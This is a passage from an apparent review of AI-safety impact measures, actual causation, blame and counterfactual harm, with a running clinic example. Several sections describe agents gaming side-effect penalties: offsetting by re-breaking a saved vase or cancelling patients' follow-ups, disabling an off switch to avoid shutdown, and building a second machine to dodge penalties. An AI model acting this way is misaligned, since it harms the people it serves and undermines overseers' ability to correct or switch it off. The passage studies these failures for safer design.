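Researchers tested these ideas between 2018 and 2020 on small reinforcement learning agents, programs that learn from rewards by trial and error, in grids of a few squares. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separated the penalty into a baseline state $s'_t$ and a measure $d$ of how far the current state $s_t$ deviates from it. For taking action $a_t$, the agent receives

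$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the task reward and $\beta$ plays the role of $\mu$.

The simplest baseline is the starting state, $s'_t = s_0$. This works if only the agent changes anything, but otherwise it penalizes the agent for changes it didn't cause, even the movement of a clock's hands. In a test called Sushi, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it at the end of the belt. Eating the sushi makes the starting state unreachable, so the agent can reduce its penalty by taking the sushi away from the person.

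The inaction baseline, $s'_t = s_t^{(0)}$, is the state the world would have reached by time $t$ if the agent had done nothing since time 0. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. This baseline differs slightly from Armstrong and Levinstein's world without the AI, because an agent that is present but does nothing can still affect its surroundings, as Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*.

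The inaction baseline fails in a different test, where the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt. In the baseline the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Suppose the penalty is one point for each step the vase stays intact. With 15 steps left, the agent loses 15 points if it keeps the vase safe, but only a few if it puts the vase back on the belt to break. It has already collected its reward, so it puts the vase back. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

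An agent at the clinic could have the same incentive. Suppose it is rewarded for every tumour it flags and penalised for any difference from how the clinic would have been without it. Of every 100 patients with tumours, 70 would have had theirs caught anyway. Another 20 get treatment only because of the agent, which keeps adding to its penalty. Once it has its reward, it could lower the penalty by cancelling their follow-up appointments. The incentive is strongest for the patients the agent helped. Offsetting can also do more damage the longer the agent waits, because people may have made decisions that rely on the original change (Naiff and Goel, 2023, *Low-impact agency*).

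Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline in *Conservative Agency* to prevent this. In the notation above, it is $s'_t = s_t^{(t-1)}$, the state that would have followed if the agent had acted as it did until the previous step and then done nothing. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, so the agent receives a penalty for the rescue at most once and gains nothing by reversing it.

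But the stepwise baseline includes the effects of the agent's past mistakes. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. At the clinic, the same comparison would not count the doctor's lost skill, because each day's baseline starts from whatever skill the doctor has left.

An inaction rollout corrects for this by simulating what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on. The designer runs one simulation from the current state and another from the baseline state, then compares them. If the agent has just put the vase on the belt, the vase breaks two steps later in the first simulation and stays whole in the second, so the agent is penalized as soon as it puts the vase there. Turner and colleagues compared the two simulations at a single later step. Krakovna and colleagues averaged the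 comparison over all later steps, giving less weight to distant ones.

### Measuring the deviation

One way to measure deviation is to ask how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. This makes all irreversible changes equally bad, so an agent that must break one egg for an omelette might as well set fire to the kitchen. Krakovna and colleagues' relative reachability measures instead how many possibilities the agent has closed off. Let $R(x;y)$ be the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$, which is 1 if the agent is already there and falls towards 0 as the journey gets longer. Then

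$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\ 0\big),$$

where $S$ is the set of all states. If travel time doesn't matter and the agent has made 3 of 12 otherwise reachable states unreachable, the deviation is 0.25.

Turner and colleagues' attainable utility preservation asks how an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most the agent could expect to earn on goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\varnothing$ stand for doing nothing. The agent's reward becomes

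$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)},$$

where $R(s,a)$ is now the task reward and $\lambda$ is the weight. Suppose there are two other goals, each worth 10 after doing nothing, and an action changes these values to 6 and 12. The changes of 4 and 2 add up to 6, and dividing by 20 gives 0.3. With the weight of 0.67 that Turner and colleagues used by default, the action costs about 0.2. The goals can be random. In their tests, five random goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour.

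This measure counts gains in ability as well as losses. If doing nothing would lead to someone switching the agent off, avoiding shutdown increases what the agent can achieve, so a penalty for losses alone would not discourage it.

A one-step comparison can also greatly understate the effect of disabling the off switch. Suppose the only other goal gives 1 point for each step the agent stays on, with each later step worth 0.996 of the one before. Disabling the switch is then worth 250 points. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty before scaling is therefore only 1. It would be much larger if the comparison used a rollout in which the agent keeps doing nothing, because that rollout ends in shutdown.

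### What happened in the gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues tried every combination of baseline and measure. They scored each agent from 0, for the undesired behaviour, to 1, for the best behaviour, and averaged over 20 runs. The Box test has no conveyor belt. The agent has to move a box out of its way, and the shortest route pushes the box into a corner for good. These are the results for relative reachability when longer journeys count as harder:

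| Baseline | Sushi | Vase on the belt | Box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting state | Takes the sushi away | Saves the vase | Avoids the corner |
| Inaction | Leaves the sushi alone | Saves the vase, then puts it back | Avoids the corner |
| Stepwise inaction, with rollouts | Leaves the sushi alone | Saves the vase | Avoids the corner |

On the Sushi and vase tests, a penalty with the wrong baseline was worse than no penalty. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 on Sushi, while relative reachability with the starting-state baseline scored 0. On the vase test, the agent with no penalty scored 0.98, while an agent with the inaction baseline scored 0. An agent needed a penalty to behave well only on Box.

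The inaction baseline did pass all three tests in a version of relative reachability that ignored travel time and counted only losses. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so in that version the agent received no penalty that it could later offset. But such an agent has no reason to avoid reversible disruption, however inconvenient.

Turner and colleagues ran five similar tests, including one with an off switch. Only the full version of attainable utility preservation passed all five. It used the stepwise baseline, rollouts and a penalty for gains as well as losses. The version with the inaction baseline failed only the vase test.

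These results showed that the baseline alone can determine how an agent behaves, but the methods are still far from practical. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model of what happens after doing nothing, and relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is impractical outside tiny grids. The measures also don't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It might choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen.

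### When the agent should undo its work

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives an example where the stepwise baseline fails even with rollouts. An agent has to go to the store and opens the front door to leave. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside.

When the agent opens the door, the rollout predicts that the vase will break, and the agent receives a penalty. One step later, the baseline already includes the open door and the coming breakage, so closing the door does not reduce the penalty. The inaction baseline does give the agent a reason to close the door behind it, because in that baseline the agent is still at home, the door is shut and the vase is whole.

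An agent should therefore undo its opening of the door but not its rescue of the vase, because the rescue is the purpose of the task and opening the door is only a means to it. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues return to the inaction baseline and rely on the task reward to stop the agent from undoing what the task was meant to achieve, for example by rewarding the agent for every step on which the vase is intact.

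They also replaced the penalty with a reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable, counting only tasks that would be achievable if the agent had done nothing. In a version that could scale to larger grids, this limit reduced the average number of times the agent took the sushi off the belt from 0.64 to 0.05 per episode.

Lindner and colleagues object that rewarding the agent for every step after the task is done gives it a reason to resist being switched off. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore other side effects, and many tasks have no clear end. They suggest using a causal graph instead. The agent could then undo its other effects, but not those caused by reaching the goal. At the clinic, treatment follows from catching a tumour, so the agent could not cancel it. This seems the most promising way to separate the two kinds of offsetting, but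 so far it covers only tasks with a definite goal state.

Chance events cause further trouble. Suppose a person walking into a room has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. Krakovna and colleagues want the agent not to interfere in the 10% of cases where the person knocks it over, and not to break it in the other 90%. The baseline then has to contain the same chance events as the actual world, much as abduction carries background factors over into a counterfactual. Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to arrange this outside a simulation.

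Lindner and colleagues favour Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison of probabilities, because in a chaotic environment any two particular histories soon diverge. But comparing probabilities can miss what the agent did. Suppose a person has a one in ten chance of knocking over a vase. An agent could prevent the person from ever doing so but break the vase itself one time in ten, and the overall chance of a broken vase would be unchanged.

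### When doing nothing is dangerous

All the inaction baselines depend on doing nothing being a sensible standard. For an agent driving a car on a highway, doing nothing probably means a crash. The stepwise baseline then contains a crash at every moment, so, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, the agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car. The inaction baseline has the same problem if the agent takes over from a human driver on the road, because the car is already moving at time 0.

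Rollouts create their own problem because they assume that the agent takes the action being judged, such as turning a steering wheel, and then never acts again. Lindner and colleagues compare this to judging a jump without allowing any preparation for the landing. On a winding road, every small correction changes where the simulated car ends up, so the agent may be penalized repeatedly for ordinary driving. According to a comment in the online discussion *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, the agent might then benefit from building a second machine to do the driving, since it would be penalized for that machine's effects only once.

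Krakovna and colleagues replied in 2020 that the baseline represents what happens by default and need not be safe. If doing nothing has a bad result, the agent didn't cause that result, and the baseline exists to filter out such results. This reply works for the person eating sushi but is much less convincing for the car, which would crash only because the human has let go of the wheel and is relying on the agent. The agent's arrival helped create the danger that is included in the baseline.

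The other reply is to choose a better default, such as following the road. An expert could write a safe policy for each task, but this takes time and isn't always possible. It also requires the detailed specification that a general penalty was supposed to avoid. Some environments have no action that amounts to doing nothing, so the designer has to invent one.

### Baselines in recent work

Recent papers still use these baselines. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the stepwise version because it penalizes each action only once and does not penalize inaction. Other papers let the designer choose the default. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent's utility is its outcome minus a weighted rate of harm, measured against a reference action that the designer can fix in advance or take from an existing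 policy.

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which is about pricing the risks of AI agents that make payments, send emails or deploy code, lets a contract set the baseline. An action has a side effect if it changes the probabilities for a listed external system, such as a financial ledger, compared with a null action or one that the contract identifies as doing nothing. The change counts only if the agent can't reverse it by itself within agreed limits of time and cost. The contract settles in advance which baseline applies, but doesn't guarantee that it is the correct one.

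Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, used the world without an agent for a different purpose. Their baseline value, $V^{\emptyset}$, is the value that people can expect, by their own preferences, if nobody deploys the agent. An agent that does better is beneficial however much it changes, and one that does worse is detrimental. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below the baseline, but that is hardly a catastrophe, so they add a second reference point. The orthogonal value, $V^{\perp}$, is the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to human preferences. In the computer game Minecraft, this could be a world of random blocks in place of a city that players had spent years building. Performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic, for $\eta$ between 0 and 1, if

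$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}.$$

In the gridworld example, people have already brought the world close to a state they like and keep improving it. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from expected further progress. The orthogonal value is 0. An agent that lowers the value to 3.9 destroys half of the difference between the baseline and orthogonal values, so its performance is 0.5-catastrophic.

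Marklund and colleagues describe the world without the agent with a separate set of transition probabilities, rather than an agent that does nothing. This avoids part of the problem with the car, because the model can include a human driver. But the baseline still starts from the world as it is when the agent becomes available. Suppose the clinic withdraws its AI after five years and considers a new agent. The baseline would be the out-of-practice doctor's 0.60 instead of the original 0.70. A new agent that raised the chance to 0.65 would count as beneficial, even though the clinic caught more tumours before it had any AI.

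## Finding the causes of a single outcome

A baseline can show that a clinic catches more tumours with its AI than without it. It doesn't identify what caused the catch of one patient's tumour, and here the but-for test often gives a poor answer. When the doctor and the AI both flag a tumour and one flag is enough for the clinic to act, neither flag is a but-for cause. With a doctor in practice, these overdetermined catches make up 50 of the clinic's 90. (Of the other 40, 10 tumours surface by themselves, and only one of the two readers can spot the remaining 30.)

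The test also fails in cases of preemption, where one cause produces an outcome before a backup can. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, so her throw is the cause and Billy's is not. The test misses this because Billy's aim was just as good, and the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw.

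Preemption occurs if the AI reads a scan first, flags a tumour that the doctor would have spotted, and takes the scan out of the doctor's queue. The AI's flag caused the clinic to find the tumour, although the clinic would have found it anyway. A good definition of causation should therefore count both flags as causes when both readers flag the tumour, but only the AI's flag when the doctor never sees the scan.

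### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

Hart and Honoré suggested that a cause need not be necessary for the outcome, only for the sufficiency of some set of conditions. The legal scholar Richard Wright developed this into the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, states it for structural causal models. A set of facts is sufficient for an outcome if it guarantees the outcome whatever values the other variables take. A fact directly causes an outcome if there is a set of other facts, possibly empty, such that:

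1. The fact, the other facts and the outcome all actually occurred.
2. The fact and the others together are sufficient for the outcome.
3. The others alone are not sufficient.

Let *A* be 1 if the AI flags the tumour, *D* be 1 if the doctor flags it, and *C* be 1 if the clinic catches it, so that $C = A \lor D$, where $\lor$ means "or". If both readers flag the tumour, $A=1$ is sufficient by itself for the catch, but the empty set of conditions is not, so the AI's flag is a cause. By the same reasoning, the doctor's flag is also a cause.

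For the queue, let *V* be 1 if the doctor is on duty and able to spot the tumour. The doctor flags it only if the AI has not, so $D = V \land \neg A$, where $\land$ means "and" and $\neg$ means "not". The AI's flag is again sufficient by itself. The doctor's availability is not a necessary part of any sufficient set, because it could lead to a catch only through a flag the doctor never made.

Many causes work through intermediate steps, so Wright's test also counts an event as a cause if a chain of direct causes links it to the outcome. This creates a new problem when the AI misses the tumour, the scan stays in the queue and the doctor catches the tumour. The AI's failure is a necessary part of what led the doctor to flag the scan, and the doctor's flag caused the clinic to catch the tumour. The test therefore counts the AI's failure to spot the tumour as a cause of the clinic catching it.

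Beckers rules this out with a counterfactual condition. Something is a cause only if some alternative to it would not have produced the same outcome along the same path or part of it. If the AI had flagged the tumour, the flag would have led directly to the tumour being caught. That direct path is part of the path from the AI through the doctor, so the AI's silence is not a cause. Beckers calls the resulting definition counterfactual NESS, or CNESS.

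### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl took a different route, which keeps the but-for test but applies it with some of the other variables held fixed. Their definition dates from 2001. They updated it in 2005, and Halpern simplified it in 2015. In the 2015 version, $\vec{X}=\vec{x}$ (one or more variables with their values) is an actual cause of an outcome $\varphi$ if it meets three conditions:

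- **AC1:** $\vec{X}=\vec{x}$ and $\varphi$ both actually happened.
- **AC2:** There are other values $\vec{x}\,'$ and a set of variables $\vec{W}$, with actual values $\vec{w}$, such that $\varphi$ would not have happened if $\vec{X}$ had been $\vec{x}\,'$ and $\vec{W}$ had stayed at $\vec{w}$.
- **AC3:** No smaller part of $\vec{X}=\vec{x}$ meets the first two conditions.

AC2 does most of the work. Let $Y(\vec{x}\,',\vec{w})$ be 1 if $\varphi$ happens when an intervention sets $\vec{X}$ to $\vec{x}\,'$ and holds $\vec{W}$ at $\vec{w}$, and 0 if it does not. With the background factors unchanged, AC2 requires

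$$Y(\vec{x}\,',\vec{w}) = 0.$$

If $\vec{W}$ is empty, this is the ordinary but-for test. AC3 excludes irrelevant additions, so dropping a lit cigarette can be the cause of a fire, but dropping it and sneezing cannot.

In the queue example, the doctor never flagged the scan, so the analyst may hold *D* at 0. If the AI had then stayed silent, nobody would have caught the tumour, so the AI's flag is a cause. When both readers flag the tumour, however, holding the doctor's flag at its actual value means the tumour is caught whatever the AI does. It is missed only if both flags are removed. Under the 2015 definition, the cause is therefore the two flags together, and each flag is only part of a cause.

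Under the two earlier versions, each flag is a cause by itself, because $\vec{W}$ could also take values it did not actually have. The analyst could suppose the doctor had raised no flag and then check whether the AI's flag mattered. But supposing that Suzy had not thrown would make Billy's throw a cause too. To prevent this, Halpern and Pearl also required the supposed cause to produce the outcome under the imagined values of $\vec{W}$, even if any of the remaining variables returned to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this condition because his rock did not actually hit the bottle.

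The 2005 update addressed a case in which Carl shoots a prisoner dead. Ann had loaded Ben's gun, but Ben didn't fire. Under the original definition, Ann's loading the gun is a cause of the death, because it would have mattered if Ben had fired and Carl had not. The update also requires that, with the gun loaded, the prisoner still die when only some of these changes are made. If Carl doesn't fire and Ben still doesn't, the prisoner lives, so Ann's action is no longer a cause. The 2015 version doesn't let the analyst suppose that Ben fired when testing Ann's action alone.

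Beckers found that the problem returns if the example is changed slightly so that Carl shoots only because Ben does not. The prisoner then survives if both Ann's and Ben's actions change, because Ben fires an empty gun and Carl does not shoot, but dies if only one of them changes. The 2015 definition therefore counts Ann's loading as part of a cause, although the gun she loaded never went off. Neither NESS nor CNESS counts it as part of a cause.

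The choice of variables can matter as much as the choice of definition. Halpern shows this with a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match would have started alone, which has the same structure as the double flag. In the clinic, an analyst could add variables for whether the catch came through the AI alone, the doctor alone or both. If the analyst holds "the doctor alone" at its actual value of 0, removing the AI's flag leaves no route to a catch. The AI's flag is then a full cause even under the 2015 definition. Halpern considers this a strength, because someone who includes the mechanism in the model presumably cares about it.

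In another of Halpern's examples, two companies pollute a river, one with 100 kilograms and the other with 60, and all the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a but-for cause. If it takes 50, the two together are the cause under the 2015 definition. If it takes 80, only the larger polluter is a cause under that definition. Under the earlier definitions, whether the smaller polluter is also a cause at 80 depends on whether the larger one could have dumped between 21 and 79 kilograms. It seems strange for the answer to depend on an amount that the larger company didn't dump.

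Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, had already argued that equations should be combined with a theory of what normally happens. For example, suppose an assassin poisons a cup only because a bodyguard has put an antidote in it. If the poison is held fixed, the victim's survival depends on the antidote, so all three versions count the antidote as a cause of survival. By the same reasoning, a software update that introduces an error and corrects it would count as a cause of the program working. Halpern avoids this result by ignoring the world with poison but no antidote, because it is less normal than the actual one.

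The 2008 paper also gives conditions under which a definition based on Wright's test agrees with the Halpern–Pearl definition, and all the examples that Halpern and Pearl had considered meet them. This makes the verdicts in ordinary cases fairly secure. For the difficult cases, Halpern admits that no definition can be convincingly proved right, and that the best one can do is show that it is useful. The search over sets of variables to hold fixed can also become infeasible in a large model, because deciding whether even a single variable is a cause under the 2015 definition is NP-complete.

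### Degrees of responsibility and blame

All these definitions give a yes or no, even when some causes seem to matter more than others. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a degree of responsibility based on the original Halpern–Pearl definition. Let *k* be the smallest number of other variables that one must change before the outcome depends on the supposed cause. The degree of responsibility is then

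$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

or 0 if the event is not a cause at all. When a candidate wins a vote 6–5, each supporter has degree 1, because any one of them could have reversed the result. When the candidate wins 11–0, five others must change sides before one vote becomes critical, so each supporter has degree 1/6.

These degrees are not shares of the outcome, because they don't add up to 1. They total 6 for the six supporters in the close vote and 11/6 for the 11 in the unanimous vote.

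If the doctor and the AI both flag a tumour, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 for catching it, because if one flag were removed, detection would depend on the other. If both miss a tumour, each one's failure to flag it is a but-for cause of the miss, with degree 1, because the clinic would have caught the tumour if either had flagged it. Each has this full responsibility even for the 10 tumours in 100 that neither can spot.

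In the queue example, the AI has degree 1 if the analyst can hold the doctor's missing flag fixed, because no other variable has to change. But this requires imagining a doctor who is on duty and could spot the tumour but doesn't flag it. If the analyst rules out this combination as unreasonable, the doctor has to be off duty before the AI's flag becomes critical, and the AI's degree falls to 1/2.

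Degree of responsibility takes no account of what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility over the situations that the agent considered possible before acting:

$$\sum_i \Pr(i) \times (\text{degree of responsibility in situation } i).$$

Suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has blame 1/10.

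Suppose a clinic manager saves time by skipping the AI for one patient with a tumour. The manager's decision is responsible for a miss only if the tumour is one that only the AI can spot. On the clinic's figures, the chance of that is 20 in 100, so the degree of blame is 0.20. It would be higher if the manager knew that the patient probably had a kind of tumour that doctors rarely see.

The result also depends on whether blame is calculated from what the agent knew or should have known, which the formula doesn't specify. In Chockler and Halpern's example, a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The blame is zero relative to what the doctor actually believed. But a lawyer could argue that the doctor should have read the literature and checked the patient's blood pressure, and the blame is high relative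 to the beliefs the doctor would then have had.

### When being a cause makes an agent responsible

Beckers sets three conditions for an agent, human or artificial, to be morally responsible for an outcome. The agent must have had control over the action, the action must have caused the outcome, and the agent must have believed that another action would avoid responsibility. For AI systems, Beckers assumes control whenever the program runs correctly. A thermostat would meet the control condition, so the other two have to exclude it.

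The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees proposed that agents are responsible for an outcome if they directly cause it, in the NESS sense, and fail to minimize the probability of *causing* it. Beckers objects that their framework, which comes from game theory, can't represent intermediate steps and so can't distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's. The second part of their definition also leads to a strange excuse.

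Suppose an assassin can turn on a switch that guarantees an explosion, and there is a 0.6 chance that a colleague will turn on another switch that also sets off the bomb. If the assassin turns the switch on, this causes the explosion only if the colleague's switch stays off, so the assassin's chance of causing it is 0.4. If the assassin leaves the switch off, the chance of causing the explosion is 0.6, because one of the bomb's detonators works only when the colleague's switch is on and the assassin's is off. Turning the switch on therefore minimizes the assassin's chance of causing the explosion, even though it raises the chance of an explosion from 0.6 to 1. On Braham and van Hees's definition, an assassin who turns it on isn't responsible.

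Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner instead consider whether the agent failed to minimize the probability of the *outcome*. This gives the right answer for the bomb, but it fails for a firing squad whose ten members all have live bullets and are certain that the others will shoot. No single shot changes the probability of death, so by this test nobody is responsible. Nor would copies of an AI agent be responsible if each could predict that the rest would do the same harm.

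Beckers combines the two conditions and gives priority to the one about the outcome. An agent who causes an outcome, in the CNESS sense, is responsible for it if another action would have made it less likely. If no other action would have done so, the agent is still responsible when one would have left the outcome equally likely but made the agent less likely to cause it. Every member of the firing squad could have refused to shoot, so all ten are responsible. This seems the best of the three answers, though it relies on a definition of causation that works in every case.

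### Harm compared with a default action

The same counterfactual methods can measure how much harm an action does. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover on their own. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% recovery rate, but doctors prefer treatment 1.

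Richens and colleagues explain the preference by comparing each patient's outcome with what would have happened under a default action $\bar{a}$, and counting only the cases where the default would have been better. If survival is all that matters, the expected harm of action *a* is the chance that a patient dies under *a* but would have lived under the default:

$$E[h \mid a] = P(Y_{\bar{a}}=1,\ Y_a=0).$$

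With no treatment as the default, treatment 1 causes no harm. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, half of whom would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Expected benefit is the chance that a patient survives with treatment but would have died without it, which is 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 for treatment 2. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both treatments, which equals the rise in the survival rate from 50% to 80%.

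An agent can avoid harm by maximizing $U-\lambda h$, where *U* is the patient's utility, *h* is the harm and $\lambda$ sets how much extra weight harm receives. Richens and colleagues applied this to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole and found that a somewhat lower dose would reduce expected harm by 90% and the treatment effect by only 2%. They also proved that no objective based only on actions and observed outcomes can replace this calculation, because if the user cares enough about outcomes, some possible change in the environment would lead an agent with such an objective to cause needless harm, even if it retrains.

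The choice of default changes the figures a lot. Suppose the clinic lets the AI read alone, and count a catch as 1 and a miss as 0. Under the simple equation for the clinic, the results are:

| Default action | Expected harm | Expected benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody reads the scan (10 tumours in 100 still surface by themselves) | 0 | 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 |
| The doctor reads alone | 0.10 | 0.20 |
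| The doctor and the AI both read | 0.10 | 0 |

Calculating these figures also requires the full model. A trial comparing the AI with the doctor would show catch rates of 0.80 and 0.70, but not that the AI misses 10 tumours in 100 that the doctor would have caught. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025), a critique with the same main title as Richens and colleagues' paper, raises a related objection with the example of a patient with latent tuberculosis. The trial data show that antibiotics have at least a one in two chance of benefiting the patient, and leave some chance of harm. But a doctor can't know before prescribing whether antibiotics would harm this particular patient. The objection matters less when a doctor can read the same scans as the AI, because their answers can then be compared for each patient.

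### The dispute over defaults

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) replace the default action with a default utility, a level of well-being the person could reasonably expect. An action harms someone if it leaves them below that level and is an actual cause of their having this outcome instead of a better one. The harm is strict if, in addition, the alternative action would not have led to a worse outcome.

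Their main objection to a default action is that anyone who takes it causes no harm by definition. Suppose a doctor follows clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. The doctor clearly harmed the patient, but if following the guidelines is the default, the calculated harm is zero. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a point of comparison and need not be the morally preferred action. They say that to find out whether the drug did harm, one should compare prescribing it with prescribing nothing.

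The two approaches also disagree about the treatments. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern calculate that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%, instead of 0% and 10%. They compare all the available options at once. Treatment 1 leaves 20% of patients to die, and treatment 2 would have saved four in five of them, which gives 16%. Treatment 2 kills 20%, and they count all of them as harmed, presumably because a treatment that kills someone before the disease can is a case of preemption.

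Richens and colleagues object that treatment 1 leaves nobody worse off than no treatment would. Doctors usually describe a medicine's risks relative to a placebo, and would call treatment 1 less effective for those patients, not harmful. Richens and colleagues also offer a counterexample. An officer decides not to swim out to a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter then kills the soldier. If the officer had tried to help, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. But if we hold fixed that the second sharpshooter did not fire, the rescue would have worked. The officer's decision is therefore an actual cause of the death and counts as harm, even though the soldier would have died either way.

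This is a serious problem for defining harm through actual causation, but Richens and colleagues need a similar device to handle preemption. If Alice robs Bob just before Eve would have, her robbery leaves him no worse off. To count it as harm, they ignore its effect on Eve and measure only the effect along the direct path from Alice to Bob. They let the analyst decide which paths to ignore.

Both approaches therefore leave important choices to whoever applies them, and the parties to a real dispute often disagree about these choices. Beckers and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, injuring its passenger, Bob. The manufacturer assumes that drivers need 10 seconds to take over, and the crash was only 8 seconds away. Its model therefore contains only two options, the fence and a worse crash, so the harm to Bob is not strict. Bob believes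 that with a warning he could have steered round the stationary car. Adding the warning as a third option makes the harm strict. The formal definition makes clear that they disagree about whether to include the warning, and evidence about Bob's reaction time could help settle this.

Their medical example resembles the clinic case. An AI that is more accurate than doctors overall misses an operable brain tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares this with what a human reader would probably have found, while the hospital argues that using the AI was the best policy. In the clinic, an AI reading alone misses 20 tumours in 100, and the doctor could have spotted half of them. The families of those 10 patients would be right to make the same complaint, even though the policy saves more patients than it fails.

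### Comparing a mixed system with a human alone

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin build the human alternative into their scheme for assigning responsibility. In their mixed system, an AI decides the cases where it is confident and refers the rest to a human. The reference action for their measure of blameworthiness is to have a human decide every case, and they reduce the blame if the mixed system saves money or time. (Other researchers have divided a whole group's blame among its members by Shapley value.)

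A test of the overall measure used school essays, with GPT-4 replacing one of two human graders. Agreement with the recorded grades was 0.478, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. Subtracting this from 1 gave the reported blameworthiness of 0.522. The recorded grades came from human graders, so this calculation treats humans grading without GPT-4 as error-free.

For single errors, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin call an error inevitable if the human alone would also have made it, and avoidable otherwise. They tested this on a set of 5,863 chest X-rays labelled as pneumonia or normal. A simple neural network was the AI, and a stronger one, ResNet-18, stood in for the doctor. The stand-in alone had an F1 score of 0.896, and the mixed system had 0.831. (F1 combines the share of pneumonia cases found with the share of pneumonia diagnoses that are correct.) The errors of the mixed system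 divided as follows:

| Did the AI refer the case? | Would the human alone have erred? | Who is responsible | Errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | The human | 2 |
| No | Yes | The AI and whoever designed the referral rule | 83 |
| No | No | The AI and whoever designed the referral rule | 73 |

The 83 errors in the middle row are the controversial ones, because a referral would have changed nothing. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin's rule is that the AI should have asked for help anyway. They support it by replacing the actual probabilities with ones that always allow that a human could help.

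The AI's part in these errors doesn't need such a special standard. One could change either the AI's answer or its failure to refer the case. A correct answer would have prevented the error whatever the human would have decided, so the wrong answer is an ordinary but-for cause. The failure to refer made no difference, so the difficult question is what part the designer of the referral rule played.

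Chockler and Halpern's definition of blame gives a simpler reason to hold the designer accountable. Nobody knew in advance which errors the human would repeat, but referral would have prevented 73 (47%) of the 156 errors that the AI did not refer. Someone who knew only this would assign the failure to refer a degree of blame of 0.47, just as a marksman with blanks has some blame for the prisoner's death. This blame is for a poor rule, and doesn't make the rule a cause of the 83 errors that the human would have repeated.

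In practice, the human-only comparison does not affect who is responsible for the errors in the table. The AI and the designer are responsible for every case the AI keeps, and the human is responsible for every case it refers. This is an advantage when people have adapted to the system. If doctors lose skill because they rely on the AI, a rule that excused it for errors a doctor would also make would excuse it more often as their skill declined.

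The scheme works less well when the AI refers a case and also misleads the human. In the mixed system, the human sees the AI's output along with the scan. A doctor who suspects pneumonia might drop the suspicion because the AI leans towards "normal". Without the AI, the doctor would have been right, so the error counts as avoidable. Part of the responsibility then goes to the designer of the referral rule, even though the rule worked. The X-ray test could hardly reveal errors of this kind, because its "doctor" was another image classifier.

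## Dividing an outcome between people and machines

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin often hold both the AI and the designer of the referral rule responsible for an error, but they don't say how much responsibility each has. Amounts are necessary for some purposes, such as sharing a bonus, training a machine that works in a team, or setting the percentages that juries assign. The clinic's leave-one-out effects, 0.20 for the AI and 0.10 for the doctor, can't be used as these amounts because they sum to only 0.30, far less than the 0.80 that the two readers add together.

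### Rewarding one agent in a team

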